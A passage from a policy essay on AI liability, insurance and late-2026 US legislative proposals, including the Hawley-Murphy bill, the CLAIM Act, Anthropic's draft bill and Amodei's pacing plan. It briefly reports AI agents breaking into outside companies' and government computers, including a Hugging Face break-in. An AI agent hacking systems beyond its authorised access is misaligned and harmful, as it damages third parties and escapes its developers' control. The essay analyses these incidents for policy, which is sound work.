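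Schwarcz and Wolff make a stronger case for collecting incident reports now than for delaying liability. A legislature can't go back and record incidents that companies kept secret, as the history of cyber insurance showed. But it doesn't need twenty years of data to decide that a developer should pay when its agent breaks into a hospital's computers. Reporting and liability can start together, with legal protection for companies that report honestly.

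### Washington's choice in late 2026

By September 2026, AI agents had broken into outside companies and government websites, and American politicians were arguing over whether to rely on the courts or write new rules.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to rely on liability. He said in a CNBC interview that the government would not give AI companies a "liability shield" (*If AI is going to destroy humanity*, Pringle, 2026). He held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face break-in and said the developers "can slow down any time they want to". David Sacks also thinks existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

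A company can be required to obey a safety rule and still have to pay for the harm it causes, so Bessent's argument rests on a mistaken assumption that a government that writes safety rules takes over responsibility from the companies. In Pringle's account, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for government involvement in safety, but neither asked for protection from lawsuits.

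Still, official approval can shield companies from lawsuits. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal approval of a medical device blocks most lawsuits under state law over its design. A year later the Court let a patient sue over a federally approved drug, because Congress had written the law on drugs differently. If a bill lets officials approve or block AI models, its drafters would need to specify whether injured people could still sue.

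Relying on existing law also makes liability hard for insurers to predict. Eastland reports that courts have set few precedents on how careful a developer must be, or on how to divide responsibility between the developer and the business that deploys an agent. An insurer can respond by charging more or adding an exclusion, but developers still won't know which precautions a court will expect.

The Trump administration kept some role for government alongside private lawsuits. President Trump rejected new safeguards but said the Justice Department should intervene if models got out of hand. On 9 October his new AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately or face unspecified consequences. This warning falls well short of a law that defines an incident and sets a deadline and a penalty.

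Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed making AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). He and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, then introduced a bill covering civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

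This bill might help insurers less than it appears to. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known, serious danger, which is harder to prove than carelessness. Victims will gain if the bill adds a new claim to those that state law already allows, but some could lose if it replaces those claims. The threat of prosecution might make executives more careful, but it would give insurers no extra reason to inspect a developer, because insurers generally can't pay a customer's criminal fines.

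Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Hawley's hearing that prosecutors may struggle to prove intent under hacking laws written for human criminals. Like Trout, he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, which would make claims easier for insurers to predict.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Of the liability proposals, this one is probably closest to what insurance needs, because competition for customers protects third parties least. On the same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate plan for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

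Other senators were discussing powers to act before harm occurred. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would require developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. It would also let the government block an unsafe release, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

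The senators had not published a text by mid-September, and two details would matter a great deal to insurers. If the government alone could enforce the new duty, violations would not create damages for an insurer to pay. The bill would also override state AI laws. If that included the ordinary state law under which injured people sue, it would remove much of the liability that AI insurance depends on. The same bill could then give officials a strong power to block models and give insurers much less reason to care about safety.

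Anthropic offered its own draft bill in October. According to *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of a catastrophe, which it defines much as the state laws on frontier models do. Developers would also have to test their models, publish the findings and let independent evaluators review the models regularly.

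None of these proposals, as reported, would make developers buy insurance.

### Amodei's November plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out principles for a federal law. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training as well as risky releases. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

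*Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic adopted its own waiting period of only 14 days. The difference may be evidence against Bessent's claim that developers can slow down whenever they want. A developer that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, so it may choose a much shorter wait than it would accept if they had to wait too. A less generous explanation is that a company can easily propose a strict law when it doesn't expect Congress to pass one.

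An insurer could write the same wait into a policy, but it is unlikely to insist on one. Suppose the wait costs the developer $200 million a year and, like the safeguard in the earlier example, halves the chance of a $1 trillion disaster. Society would gain $500 million a year, but an insurer with a $10 billion policy would save only $5 million in claims, a fortieth of what the wait costs its client. The insurer would also learn little during the wait, because the model would be used mostly inside the company and would cause few everyday claims.

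A compulsory wait could also be a mistake. If the yearly chance of the disaster were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, halving it would save society only $50 million a year, a quarter of what the wait would cost. Amodei's plan would make public officials responsible for that judgment, and although they might judge badly, they would have a reason to count the whole loss to society.

The plan's prospects were uncertain in early December. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reported an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic, and Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture. But Democrats had won both chambers of Congress in November and were preparing bills on independent testing, consumer protection and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

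Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 2027, including the Hawley-Murphy bill and the FRONTIER Act, will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress. President Trump could veto whatever that Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Unless he changes his mind or enough Republicans join the Democrats, developers may face little more than existing liability law and the state rules for some time.

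### Would insurance give lawmakers an excuse?

Insurance could make public rules less likely. If insurers seem to have AI risk under control, legislators may see no reason to fund an expert agency. The government would then be unprepared if insurers withdrew, or if a disaster showed that they had been checking the wrong things. Trout calls this worry "very warranted" and says it deserves its own paper.

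The best evidence that insurance can delay public regulation is how long Congress took to require companies to report cyberattacks. But Congress might have been just as slow without cyber insurance, since many companies would still have opposed a reporting law.

Trout replies that private regulation can also support public regulation. Insurers sometimes test a safety standard and then lobby the government to require it, as they did with airbags. Companies and governments can share information, as in Trout's example of a centre through which financial companies exchange warnings about cyberattacks. The threat of government intervention can also make private regulators stricter.

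These replies are most convincing where the state is already strong. Powerful regulators supervise the banks that share information, and the NRC backed the nuclear industry's private inspectors. If insurance led Congress to stop building an agency for AI, the threat of government intervention would become less credible, so insurers might relax their own standards.

Insurers might also lobby against stricter liability once they had sold a lot of AI cover. Trout offers three reasons not to worry too much. Lawyers for injured people oppose insurers' lawyers within the profession. Courts often award more when they know a defendant is insured. A study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign that insurers had much influence. The study is fairly reassuring, but larger awards could give insurers more reason to seek limits on damages.

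So far, politicians who oppose new AI rules haven't needed insurance as an excuse. Bessent and Sacks appeal to liability law. Roll Call reports that in September the White House had AI executives sign safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". A working insurance market would give opponents another argument, but removing that argument would probably not change many votes.

Insurance could also produce evidence for supporters of new rules. An insurer that had paid for a hundred accidents could tell legislators what caused them and how much prevention would have cost. But it might keep that knowledge private, because its claims records give it an advantage over rivals. A law that made AI insurance compulsory could therefore require insurers to send their claims data and test results to a public agency every year. The federal terrorism insurance programme already makes insurers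 give the Treasury yearly data about their policies. Staff at the agency receiving the AI data would learn from it and could see whether insured developers were becoming safer. Without that data, legislators might not find out that insurers were failing to reduce risk until after a serious accident.
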